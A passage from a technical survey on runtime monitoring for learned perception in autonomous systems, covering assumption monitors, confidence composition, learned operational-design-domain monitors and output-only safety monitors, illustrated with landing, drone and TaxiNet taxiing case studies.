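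*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) shows that adding a second measurement can make estimates more consistent but leave them biased. The paper's simulated system tracks drones by their radio echoes. With one transmitter and a single row of antennas, the system could not determine the drone's altitude, and the final estimates from five simulated flights varied by 12.7 m. Adding either a second transmitter or a vertical dimension to the antennas reduced the spread to 0.2 m. With the second transmitter, the estimate was 55.3 m for a true altitude of 55 m, but with the extended antennas, the estimates had a bias of 6 m.

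## Monitoring the contract's assumptions instead of its guarantee

Glare, spray and fog cause many of the errors that sensors share. A vehicle can often detect these conditions even when it cannot measure the errors they produce. An assumption monitor checks whether the vehicle is still operating under the conditions for which engineers established the contract, without examining the error itself.

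### From the conditions to the bound

Conformance is an implication:

if x ∈ X and e ∈ E, then h(x, e) ∈ M(x)

In the running example, engineers might have established the bound 0.5 + 0.1x for distances up to 100 m, in daylight and on dry roads. A light sensor and a rain sensor can then check the daylight and dry-road assumptions. If all three assumptions hold, the output's error is within the bound, and nobody has to know the exact distance.

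The error bound is the perception module's guarantee under the conditions its contract assumes. It is also an assumption of the safety proof, which shows that the vehicle stops in time if the module's outputs obey the bound. Most of the checks described so far test the bound, whereas an assumption monitor tests the conditions from which it follows.

This inference works only if the vehicle can observe the conditions and the conditions are sufficient for the bound. Daylight alone is not sufficient if the camera also fails on wet roads. The evidence linking the conditions to the bound must also still apply. If a software update replaces the perception network, measurements made with the old network become irrelevant, but a light sensor would not detect the change.

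If the contract is statistical, so is the conclusion. Suppose the conditions hold in 98% of the cases that the monitor passes, and 95% of the outputs conform in the cases where they hold. The probability that a passed output conforms is then at least 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93%. When the conditions fail, the bound may or may not hold.

### Narrowing the conditions until safety can be proved

The conditions must also be narrow enough for the resulting contract to prove safety. Suppose the camera errs by at most 0.5 + 0.1x in daylight but by up to 1 + 0.4x at dusk. A contract covering both conditions would allow an output of 17.8 at a true distance of 12 m. The controller, which brakes when the output is 17 or less, might start braking too late. If engineers exclude dusk, they can use the smaller bound, and the original proof applies.

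DAREPC, the algorithm by Li and colleagues, automates this process. It needs a set of starting states, a range of environments and a nominal environment in which the system can succeed.

1. Learn a contract M for the current range of environments with LearnContract.
2. Compute the states that the system could reach if the outputs could take any value in M(x).
3. If these states always stay inside the requirement R, return the contract and the range of environments.
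4. If at some time all of them lie outside R, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the set of starting states in two, remove environments in which the estimates are far from the true values, and repeat.

Li and colleagues prove that DAREPC terminates if the system satisfies or violates the requirement with some margin, and if the learned contract converges to the module's real outputs as the set of environments narrows to the nominal one. They tested the convergence on 80,000 landing samples. After six rounds of narrowing, 62,638 samples remained, the contract was tighter, and the share of outputs inside it had risen from 85.9% to 89.1%.

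The landing system tests varied the intensity of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 and the angle of a spotlight representing the sun from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. After 12 rounds, DAREPC had removed much of the region with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a patch with ambient light close to the nominal value of 1.0 and sun angles of 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees), because glare hid the runway markings from the network. At the same sun angles, the system worked with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, since the sun made up for the missing light. A monitor with separate limits for light and sun angle could not represent this region.

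The 30 safe landings described earlier all took place in the accepted environments. In the removed environments, eight of ten simulated landings violated the requirement. For a wider set of starting positions, DAREPC returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it violated the requirement.

For the drone that flies through gates, the two properties were fog and ambient light. DAREPC took 23 rounds to reach the accepted environments, which lie close to clear air and full light. All 20 simulated flights in these conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 outside them violated the requirement. In both studies, the conditions separate safe runs from unsafe ones well, but the samples are small and come from the simulators that supplied the training data.

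### Which conditions a vehicle can measure

Engineers can work out the sun's direction from a clock, a map position and an almanac, but not whether a cloud covers the sun or how strongly a wet runway reflects its light. Ambient light is harder to use, because the simulator's intensity of 0.6 is a rendering parameter with no physical unit. Engineers would have to find out which reading of a real light sensor corresponds to it. They would also have to find a real measurement that corresponds to the drone's fog parameter, which runs from 0 for clear air to 1 for heavy fog.

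Measurement errors also reduce the range that a monitor can accept. If the light reading may be wrong by 0.1, the monitor has to reject everything within 0.1 of a removed environment. The glare patch is 0.15 wide in ambient light, so the monitor would have to treat it as 0.35 wide.

The proof for the landing system also assumes that the aircraft starts within a stretch 10 m long, at an altitude of 118 to 122 m, with a heading within 0.06 degrees of the reference and a speed within 1 cm/s of 10 m/s. These are conditions on the true state. A camera like the one described earlier could not confirm a starting position to within 10 m, because an error of one pixel at 2.3 km shifts its distance estimate by about 700 m. The aircraft has to meet these conditions only at the start, but it needs another instrument to confirm them.

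A condition on the true state can make the check circular. Suppose engineers established the running example's contract only for distances up to 60 m, and the camera reports 50 m. If the contract applied, the vehicle would be at most 56.1 m away and the condition would hold. But the monitor has to check whether the contract applies. The camera might also report 50 m when the vehicle is 80 m away, a distance at which nobody has tested it.

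*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents controlled by language models, describes a monitor that estimates the state of the world from sensor and perception data. A fixed rule then decides whether that estimate lies in the certified operating conditions. The decisions are easy to audit because identical estimates always yield identical verdicts. But a vehicle at 80 m that estimates its distance as 50 m would receive the same wrong verdict every time.

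An independent instrument removes the circularity, and it can be much less accurate than one used to test the bound. If a radar with an error of up to 10 m reads 50 m or less, the vehicle is within 60 m. The same radar is too inaccurate to test whether the camera meets the contract's 2.5 m error bound at 20 m.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, chose conditions that an aircraft can measure in this way. Their network looks for people on the landing site of an air taxi, and they tested its monitor in flight on a small unmanned aircraft. The operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed a component, consists of:

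- an altitude of 20 to 50 m, because people cover fewer pixels from higher up;
- a speed of up to 10 m/s, because faster flight can blur the image;
- a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, because people look different from the side;
- a position inside a marked part of the airfield, where the background is uniform.

The monitor also compares each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) and number of edges with fixed limits and with the training images. The aircraft can check all of these conditions without knowing whether there are people below. However, Torens and colleagues set the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, so there is no proof that the detector works whenever the conditions hold. The aircraft also leaves the validated conditions during the last 20 m of a landing, when it drops below the lower altitude limit.

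### Combining uncertain assumptions

A monitor may be able to estimate the probability that an assumption holds even when it cannot observe the assumption directly. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines such estimates into a single confidence that a safety proof applies. The proofs need assumptions about the starting state, the motion model and the relation between the sensor data and the true state. The last assumption is a perception contract, although the paper does not call it one.

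Engineers first find a logical formula over the assumptions that is sufficient for safety. If the proof needs both a valid starting state A₁ and a valid model A₂, the formula is "A₁ and A₂". If either of two redundant sensors is enough, the formula is "A₁ or A₂". They then build a monitor for each assumption, whose output M is a number between 0 and 1. The monitor is calibrated if the assumption holds in 80% of the cases in which M is 0.8. Ruchkin and colleagues use three measures of how far a monitor falls short of this:

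expected calibration error (ECE) = average of |P(A | M) − M|

maximum calibration error (MCE) = largest value of |P(A | M = p) − p| over all p

conservative calibration error (CCE) = largest value of p − P(A | M = p) over all p

Suppose a monitor reports 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The assumption holds in 80% of the cases where it reports 0.9 and in 50% of the cases where it reports 0.3. The ECE is 0.15 and the MCE is 0.2. The CCE is only 0.1, because it measures only overconfidence and the monitor is underconfident at 0.3. If the CCE is zero or negative, the monitor never overstates the probability.

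Ruchkin and colleagues calibrate a monitor with Platt scaling, which uses two parameters to adjust the log-odds of the monitor's output M, log(M/(1 − M)). They fit them to recorded cases in which they know whether the assumption held, and can penalize overconfidence more heavily.

The simplest way to combine the monitors for "A₁ and A₂" is to multiply their confidences, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The alternative is a weighted average that gives more weight to the monitor with the smaller variance. With equal weights, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.85. But if one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly fails, the equally weighted average is 0.5, even though "A₁ and A₂" is certainly false.

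The theorems reflect this difference. If the two monitors have maximum calibration errors e₁ and e₂, and certain independence conditions hold, then

ECE of the product ≤ max(4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂)

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the limit is 0.14. The corresponding limit for an equally weighted average is 0.60, and it can never fall below 0.5.

Even a good product of the confidences can be overconfident. If the product is p, and p is above both errors e₁ and e₂, the theorems guarantee only that both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (p − e₁)(p − e₂). With errors of 0.05, a product of 0.9 guarantees a probability of at least 72%. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also try the squared product, which is lower.

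They state that treating the assumptions as independent is cautious unless a common cause violates both. For an "and" formula, the opposite seems true. If each assumption fails 10% of the time and they always fail together, both hold 90% of the time, but assuming independence gives only 81%. A common cause is dangerous for an "or" formula. If two redundant sensors each fail 10% of the time, assuming independence gives a 99% chance that at least one works, but the chance is only 90% if they always fail together.

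### From confidence in the assumptions to safety

A confidence in the assumptions is useful as a prediction of safety only if the system is usually unsafe when they fail. Ruchkin and colleagues call this property safety relevance. A model is safety-relevant up to e₁ if at most a fraction e₁ of the real system's runs that the model cannot reproduce are safe. The assumptions are safety-relevant up to e₂ if the same holds for the model's runs that violate them. If e₃ is the combined monitor's ECE for the assumptions, then

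ECE for safety ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃

The limit on overconfidence doesn't require safety relevance. The system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions holding. If a monitor's confidence doesn't exceed the probability that the assumptions hold, it also doesn't exceed the probability that the system is safe.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. One is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must gather speed on one slope to climb the opposite one, here within 110 steps. The error in its position measurement can be as large as the car's speed, so the error bound depends on the state. One assumption covers the starting position and the sensor errors. The other is that the hill is the gentler of two possible hills and that the measurements fit the model. ModelGuard, the consistency test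 by Carpenter and colleagues, monitors this second assumption.

The other system is an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. In a third of its runs, a fin could jam. The first assumption is again a condition on the true state, in this case the vehicle's current distance and heading. A particle filter, which represents the possible states as weighted samples, uses the vehicle's sensor data to estimate the probability that the condition holds. ModelGuard again tests whether the data fit the model.

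The table compares the monitors as predictors of safety. AUROC here measures how well a monitor ranks safe cases above unsafe ones.

| Monitor | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUROC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.66 |
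| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.82 |
| Squared product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.78 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.83 |

The product was better than either monitor alone on every measure, and better than the average. Logistic regression was less overconfident than the product, but engineers have to fit it to joint recordings of both monitors, whereas they can develop each monitor separately if they use the product.

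The product still overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in its worst range of confidence. A stronger penalty for overconfidence removed this error for the underwater vehicle but raised the ECE from 0.107 to 0.31. The penalty hardly helped for the mountain car, because ModelGuard's most confident outputs became less conservative. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such a monitor for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

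The theorems give only a loose bound for these particular monitors. In the car study, the individual monitors had maximum calibration errors of about 0.16 and 0.32, so the upper bound on the product's ECE for the assumptions is at least 0.53, while the measured value was 0.087. As with the inverse perception contract of Sun and colleagues, the evidence that the method works is experimental.

### Learning conditions that sensors can observe

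Engineers can start from the available sensor data and learn which patterns precede trouble, instead of choosing conditions first and then looking for sensors to check them. This approach builds on *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for learning monitors from simulated runs. Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (2025), restates the formal definitions from the group's later work and tests a variant of it.

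Let τ be a complete history of the system, obs(τ) the part of it that the monitor can observe, and d a number of future steps. An observed record σ belongs to the operational design domain if

every history τ with obs(τ) = σ satisfies the specification for the next d steps, however it continues

This is as strict as the verdict "satisfied", which also requires that no candidate fails. A monitor approximates this set with a classifier. In each training cycle, a simulator generates runs, and a program labels every short window of observations by whether a violation occurs d steps later. The classifier is trained on these labels and then run in new simulations, and the cases it misclassifies are added to the training data.

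Cluitmans trained decision trees to predict whether a car would hit a parked car one second later. The trees received five successive readings of distance, steering angle and closing speed. In the simplest scenario, the tree also received a signal for whether both cars were in the same lane, and no collisions occurred in 50 cycles. In a harder scenario, the share of runs with a collision fell to almost zero after about 20 cycles. When the car had to pull out from behind the parked car, there were few collisions, but in some of the later cycles the monitor raised an alarm in almost every run.

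The distance sensors in these simulations return the exact distance to the parked car, so the trees were never exposed to a wrong perception output. The framework could still apply to a perception contract if the specification became |y − x| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1x. The simulator has access to x and can label the windows, while during operation the monitor would use only light, rain, speed and similar signals.

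Suppose the camera can slip in its mount at any time without changing any of the monitored signals. Every observed record is then compatible with a violation, so under the strict definition the domain is empty and a perfect monitor would always raise an alarm. If the simulations leave out this fault, the monitor learns not to raise an alarm for it.

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) also learns monitors for systems that lack the true values during operation, focusing mainly on changes after deployment. More recent work develops the conditions themselves. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) combines the operational design domain with uncertainty estimates and an analysis of what causes the risks, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical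 AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives operating conditions from data.

### When the assumptions hold and the bound fails

Even a perfect assumption monitor has the weaknesses of the contract it relies on. For example, a contract with 95% average conformance may hold for every output on 90% of the states but for only half of the outputs on the remaining 10% (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%).

Suppose the vehicle approaches from 100 m and receives a camera output every 2 m. The camera is exact except between 9 and 19 m from the obstacle, where half of its outputs are 25 m whatever the true distance. The vehicle should brake at 16 m, when a correct output first falls below 17 m. It needs 10 m to stop, so the output at 10 m is the last that can prevent a collision. If errors are independent, all four outputs from 16 to 10 m are wrong in one approach out of 16, and the vehicle hits the obstacle.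 If errors persist through the whole stretch, it hits the obstacle in half of all approaches. The weather is fine throughout, and the monitor passes every output.

As with a learned inverse, the mix of states can change while every condition stays within its range, and a monitor that checks only the ranges would not detect the change. The drone's conformance rose from 72.4% on the samples that LearnContract drew to 93.6% in the 20 simulated flights, but a different mix could also have lowered it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, as Torens and colleagues quote it, defines an operational design domain by both the range and the distribution of each parameter.

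Measuring conformance separately for each band of distances would reveal the weakness between 9 and 19 m. But engineers could not exclude that band, because the vehicle has to either brake within it to avoid the obstacle or pass through it on the way to the obstacle. They would have to improve the camera or make the vehicle brake earlier.

### When the assumptions fail and the system stays safe

Assumptions that are sufficient for safety are seldom necessary, so some alarms are needless, and a monitor that stops every run in which the assumptions fail will stop some that would have been safe. In the study by Ruchkin and colleagues, the mountain car was still safe in 18% of the cases in which its assumptions failed, and the underwater vehicle in 6%. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, 2 of 10 landings and 1 of 20 drone flights outside the accepted environments still met the requirement.

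Real monitors also raise alarms when the assumptions hold. Either kind of alarm can lead to an aborted landing, which takes time and fuel, or an emergency stop on a motorway, which can itself cause an accident. Engineers can widen the conditions to avoid alarms, but they then have to prove safety for a larger range of errors. Ruchkin and colleagues faced the same conflict with their models, so they started with simple ones they could verify and extended them step by step as long as verification still succeeded.

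### Conditions that nobody listed

DAREPC's published landing analysis covers ambient light and sun angle, but not a scratched lens, a repainted runway or a camera that has slipped in its mount. In the drone study, the flight path also matters, because the perception module uses earlier images and sharp turns can make its estimates worse. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path, so the contract's measured conformance may not apply to a drone on another route, even in perfect light. They leave detecting when operating conditions differ from those in the samples to future work.

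General measures of image quality can detect some unlisted conditions. A monitor like that of Torens and colleagues could reject a badly blurred image whether the cause was speed, dirt or a loose lens. But these measures may miss a camera that points two degrees too high, because its images can have normal brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.

Ruchkin and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that engineers need not list every hazard. ModelGuard tests whether the data fit the model, so it can detect a jammed fin even if no engineer anticipated that fault. However, it can detect only faults that make the data inconsistent with the model. The camera that always reads 4 m too long produces data that fit the model, so it would pass this test too.

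## Safety conditions stated on perception outputs alone

Engineers can test whether the sequence of outputs so far keeps the vehicle safe whatever the true state is, instead of whether an output is within its error bound. This condition is called an output-only assumption, and it refers to neither the true state nor the contract. It can protect a vehicle from the camera that reads 4 m too long even if no check ever detects the error.

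Suppose the vehicle in the running example again starts at the marker 100 m from the obstacle, moves 1.9 to 2.1 m closer each step and needs 10 m to stop. It is at least 11.8 m away at step 42, but could be only 9.7 m away at step 43. The controller brakes when an output is 17 m or less, so the vehicle is certain to stop in time if and only if at least one output up to step 42 is that low. A monitor can check this without knowing x, and can apply the brakes itself if no such output has arrived by step 42. The camera with a constant offset of 10 m, which caused a collision without any suspicious output, reports 26 m at step 42. The monitor then brakes at a true distance of 16 m, and the vehicle stops in time.

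This monitor uses the camera's outputs only to work out whether the controller has braked, not as evidence of the vehicle's position, so in effect it tracks the time elapsed since the vehicle was at a known position. The correction by Miao and colleagues also responds to danger rather than to wrong outputs, but it still depends on the contract.

### The weakest assumption

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derive such conditions automatically in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). They model each component as a labelled transition system, which is a set of states, including a starting state, with labelled transitions between them. A label might be "the network reports the centre" or "turn left". A trace is the sequence of labels along a path from the starting state. When two systems run in parallel, they take transitions with a shared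 label together and all others separately. Hiding a label replaces it with τ, which marks a step invisible from outside.

They divide the system into two parts. The controller and the vehicle's dynamics form M₁, which engineers can model. The camera and the neural network form M₂, which nobody can model precisely. With perfect perception, M₁ has to be safe, and a model checker, a program that searches all reachable states, can confirm this. The analysis then assumes the opposite, that the network may report anything at any time, and computes which reports would have to be excluded. The result is the weakest assumption A, defined by the property that for every possible perception module N,

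M₁ combined with N is safe if and only if N satisfies A

"Weakest" means that A excludes an output only when safety requires it. If engineers could prove that the real network satisfies A, they would know that the whole system is safe, but they cannot prove this for a large network in changing light. Instead, a monitor compares the network's outputs with A as the system runs and stops the system at the first output that A excludes.

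### Building the monitor

The algorithm takes M₁, a safety property P and an alphabet, which is the set of labels that may appear in the assumption. For a monitor that has no access to the true state, the alphabet contains only the perception outputs.

1. **Compose.** Run M₁ in parallel with an automaton that enters an error state as soon as P fails.
2. **Hide.** Replace every label outside the alphabet with τ, including the controller's commands and the true states.
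3. **Propagate errors backwards.** If a hidden step leads from a state to the error state, mark that state as an error too, because no perception output can prevent the step. If the alphabet includes true states, do the same for steps that carry those labels, since the network can't choose where the vehicle goes.
4. **Determinise.** Group together all the states that the system could be in after the same sequence of outputs. Each group becomes one state of the monitor, and a group that contains an error counts as an error.
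5. **Complete.** If the system could never produce some output at a given point, send that output to an extra state that accepts everything.
6. **Remove the error state** and all transitions into it.

The remaining automaton accepts an output sequence only if no possible run with those outputs reaches an error. Step 4 tracks possible states much as the consistent-set test does, but because the network may be arbitrarily wrong, an output here rules out no states and only shows which command the controller will issue next.

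Hiding the true state also makes the condition stricter because of step 4. Suppose the same outputs could have led to two true states, and the next output is safe in one but unsafe in the other. If the alphabet includes true states, the assumption can forbid that output only in the state where it is unsafe. Otherwise, it has to forbid the output in both. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a smaller alphabet never yields a more permissive assumption, and note that the assumption may then permit no behaviour at all.

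### An aircraft on a taxiway

In the case study, an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

The coarsest model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right columns, with the centre reaching 2.7 m to either side of the line. It also divides headings into left, straight and right, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees. The controller chooses its command from the reported column and heading:

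- **Go straight** if the report is left column pointing right, centre pointing straight, or right column pointing left.
- **Turn right** if the report is left column pointing straight or left, or centre pointing left.
- **Turn left** in the three mirror-image cases.

The table shows what each command does to the aircraft's true state.

| True state | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
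| Centre, straight (start) | no change | left column, pointing left | right column, pointing right |
| Right column, pointing right | leaves taxiway | right column, straight | turns too far |
| Right column, straight | no change | centre, pointing left | leaves taxiway |
| Centre, pointing left | left column, pointing left | turns too far | centre, straight |
| Left column, pointing left | leaves taxiway | turns too far | left column, straight |
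| Left column, straight | no change | leaves taxiway | centre, pointing right |
| Centre, pointing right | right column, pointing right | centre, straight | turns too far |

The aircraft starts in the centre and points straight. Three reports lead to the command "go straight", which keeps it there, so the network can output them in any order, for any length of time, without triggering the monitor. Two of the three give the wrong column and the wrong heading, but neither changes the aircraft's motion.

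Now suppose the first report is "left column, straight". The monitor accepts this wrong report, and the controller turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right column, pointing right. If the next report is "centre, straight", the monitor rejects it before the controller can respond by going straight, which would take the aircraft off the taxiway. At this point the monitor accepts only the three reports that would make the controller turn left. It would have accepted "centre, straight" as the first report, so the condition applies to sequences of outputs, not to single outputs.

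If the alphabet includes the true state, the same analysis yields a perception contract, whose parts Păsăreanu and colleagues call local specifications. For example, when the aircraft is truly in the right column and pointing right, the network must return one of the three reports that lead to a left turn. Engineers need labelled images to check the contract, so they can use it in development but not in operation. The contract is more lenient than the usual requirement that the network report the true state, because it allows every harmless mistake. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, their industry partner uses these specifications to help decide what to require of the network.

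### What hiding the true state costs

In this model, the monitor can track the aircraft's true state exactly without observing it. The starting state is known, each output determines a command, and each command determines the next true state, so every group formed in step 4 has a single member. The monitor therefore has one state for each combination of column and heading that the aircraft can reach. On a grid with n columns, that is 3n − 2 states, because two of the 3n combinations are unreachable, such as the leftmost column pointing right.

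| Columns | States in M₁ | States in the monitor | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The monitor becomes too restrictive when the starting state is uncertain. Suppose the aircraft initially points straight but may be in any of the three columns. Turning left is fatal from the left column, and turning right is fatal from the right column, so the monitor accepts only reports that lead to the command "go straight" for the rest of the run. If the aircraft is in the left column and a perfect network reports this, the controller tries to steer back to the centre, but the monitor stops the aircraft because it cannot rule out that the aircraft is in the right column. If the aircraft could start either in the right column pointing right or in the left column pointing left, the first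 case requires a left turn and the second a right turn, so the monitor rejects all nine possible reports.

Uncertainty about the motion is just as serious a problem. In the model, an aircraft with a "straight" heading stays in its column, but a real aircraft that points 10 degrees to one side moves 1.7 m sideways for every 10 m it travels. If the network kept outputting "centre, straight" during such a drift, the aircraft would reach the edge from the centre line after travelling about 46 m, and every output would pass the monitor. The finer grids used by Păsăreanu and colleagues would not help, because they refine only the columns and keep three ranges of heading.

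In a more faithful model, an aircraft told to go straight could stay in its column or drift into a neighbouring one. After one "go straight" command from the start, the aircraft could be in any column, and every next command could take it off the taxiway from at least one of them. The monitor would accept the first report and reject every possible second one. A monitor with access to the true state could let the aircraft steer back to the centre after each drift, and the run could continue indefinitely.

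The algorithm does not look ahead to avoid such dead ends, because it excludes only outputs that could lead to an error, and stopping does not count as an error. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a stricter test for systems that choose actions without full knowledge of their state. A set of possible states counts as winning only if it is safe now and some action leads only to winning sets, up to a fixed horizon. If going straight were the only available action in the drifting model, the starting set would fail this test, and the planner would detect the failure before the aircraft moved.

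### How soon the monitor stops the aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, to confirm that the monitored system never violates either safety requirement. PRISM used an equivalent model of the controller and the dynamics, so the result confirms that the algorithm works as intended but does not show how well the model represents a real aircraft.

They also calculated how often the monitor would intervene. For each true column and heading, they counted how often the network reported each possible value on 11,108 images, a method from *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). For both networks they compared, the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run became longer, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate one.

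The limit of 1 is expected, because a long enough run will almost certainly contain an alarm if every stretch of it has at least some fixed chance of one. The time to the first alarm matters more, and it can be calculated for one of the networks from the published code. When the aircraft is in the centre and points straight, that network reports the wrong heading 32.5% of the time. If errors in column and heading are independent, as they are in the code, half of all runs end in an alarm by the eleventh output, and the average run lasts about 15 outputs.

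Every one of these alarms is justified within the model, because the monitor knows the true state there and rejects a report only if the resulting command would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. The network and the controller therefore cause the short runs, at least on this coarse grid. Even so, Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes the monitor as safe but says it prevents the system from operating. The monitor also needs a safe state to fall back on, and although an aircraft can stop on a taxiway, it cannot stop on final approach.

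### Alarms and contract violations

An output-only monitor can stop a vehicle even when its camera has satisfied its contract throughout. In the running example, a vehicle that closes only 1.9 m a step is 20.2 m away at step 42. A perfect camera reports 20.2 m and the controller rightly continues, but the monitor brakes because a faster vehicle with the same camera outputs could be at 11.8 m. If the starting distance is known only to be between 90 and 110 m, the monitor must brake by step 38, when the vehicle may still be nearly 38 m from the obstacle. If nothing is known about the starting distance, no run can be certified, since the vehicle may already be too close to stop.

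The monitor also accepts many outputs that violate the contract, such as an estimate of 10 m when the true distance is 100 m, which makes the vehicle brake far too early but keeps it safe. This is an advantage if the system only has to avoid collisions. But if an engineer wants to know whether a camera has slipped in its mount, the monitor may give no warning while the fault is harmless and then intervene when there is only time to brake.

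Unlike a monitor of environmental assumptions, an output-only monitor needs no list of weather conditions or camera faults, because it allows for every possible output. It depends entirely on a correct starting state and motion model, and the motion model must be precise enough that the set of possible states does not grow. On a long drive, the vehicle would therefore need occasional position fixes from another instrument.

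The number of states is also an obstacle. The taxiing model has only two coordinates, one of which takes three values, but a grid with four coordinates and 100 intervals for each has 100 million cells. If the starting state or the motion is uncertain, step 4 may also have to create a monitor state for each of many sets of cells, and a grid of n cells has 2ⁿ subsets. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest merging outputs that lead to the same command, which reduces the alphabet but not the number of true states.

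### From possible states to probable ones

Later work mostly replaces the worst case with probabilities. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, address the known start and the changing environment, again with TaxiNet. The network estimated the heading range correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so they measured its errors separately for each kind of light. For a stretch of taxiing in one kind of light, they compute a vector b, which gives the probability of an error from each starting state, and a matrix A, which gives the probability of ending in each safe state. If the vector x describes how likely each starting state is, the probability of an error is x·b. For two stretches in succession, b becomes

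b₁ + A₁b₂

because the aircraft can fail in the first stretch, or survive it and fail in the second. A linear program then finds the worst x within stated limits, so engineers no longer need to know the exact start. They do this calculation before the aircraft moves, and it provides no monitor.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) also uses only observations, but changes when a monitor must raise an alarm. A correct monitor raises an alarm on every unsafe observation sequence, where a risk threshold such as 0.25 determines which sequences count as unsafe. A barely possible state, which would force an alarm under Păsăreanu's rule, no longer does so. However, the model must include the probabilities of the sensor's errors, which the original method did not require.

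Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measured the drawbacks of the two approaches on a taxiing model with 16 states. They used shields, which let the system choose another command when one is blocked, whereas an output monitor can only stop the system. One shield, from earlier work by Carr and colleagues, tracks the set of states with a probability above zero. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) defines the update of such a set, which keeps every state that the last action could have reached and in which the latest observation is possible. This uses more evidence than an output-only monitor does, because an observation can rule states out.

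The shield still could not guarantee safety from any set of states. None of the 200 simulated runs, each up to 20 steps long, finished safely. The shield left the aircraft without a permitted command in 91% of them, and the other 9% failed.

Scarbro and Mangal's own shield also tracks how likely each state is. It uses labelled data to estimate an interval for each error probability, then computes a set of probability distributions over the true state that includes every distribution consistent with those intervals and the history. It permits a command only if the command is safe with probability at least β under every distribution in the set. With β = 0.9, 53% of the runs finished safely, 21.5% were left without a permitted command and 25.5% failed. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result. If the true error probabilities lie within the intervals, the aircraft stays safe for 20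 steps with probability at least 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, whereas 74.5% of the runs avoided failure.

A failure rate of one in four would be unacceptable for a real aircraft, and Scarbro and Mangal suggest that much of it arises because the sensor leaves several positions plausible after each reading. The calculation is also slow, taking 83 milliseconds per decision on the taxiing model, compared with 9.4 microseconds for a shield that tracks a single distribution. It was infeasible on a benchmark with 344 states.
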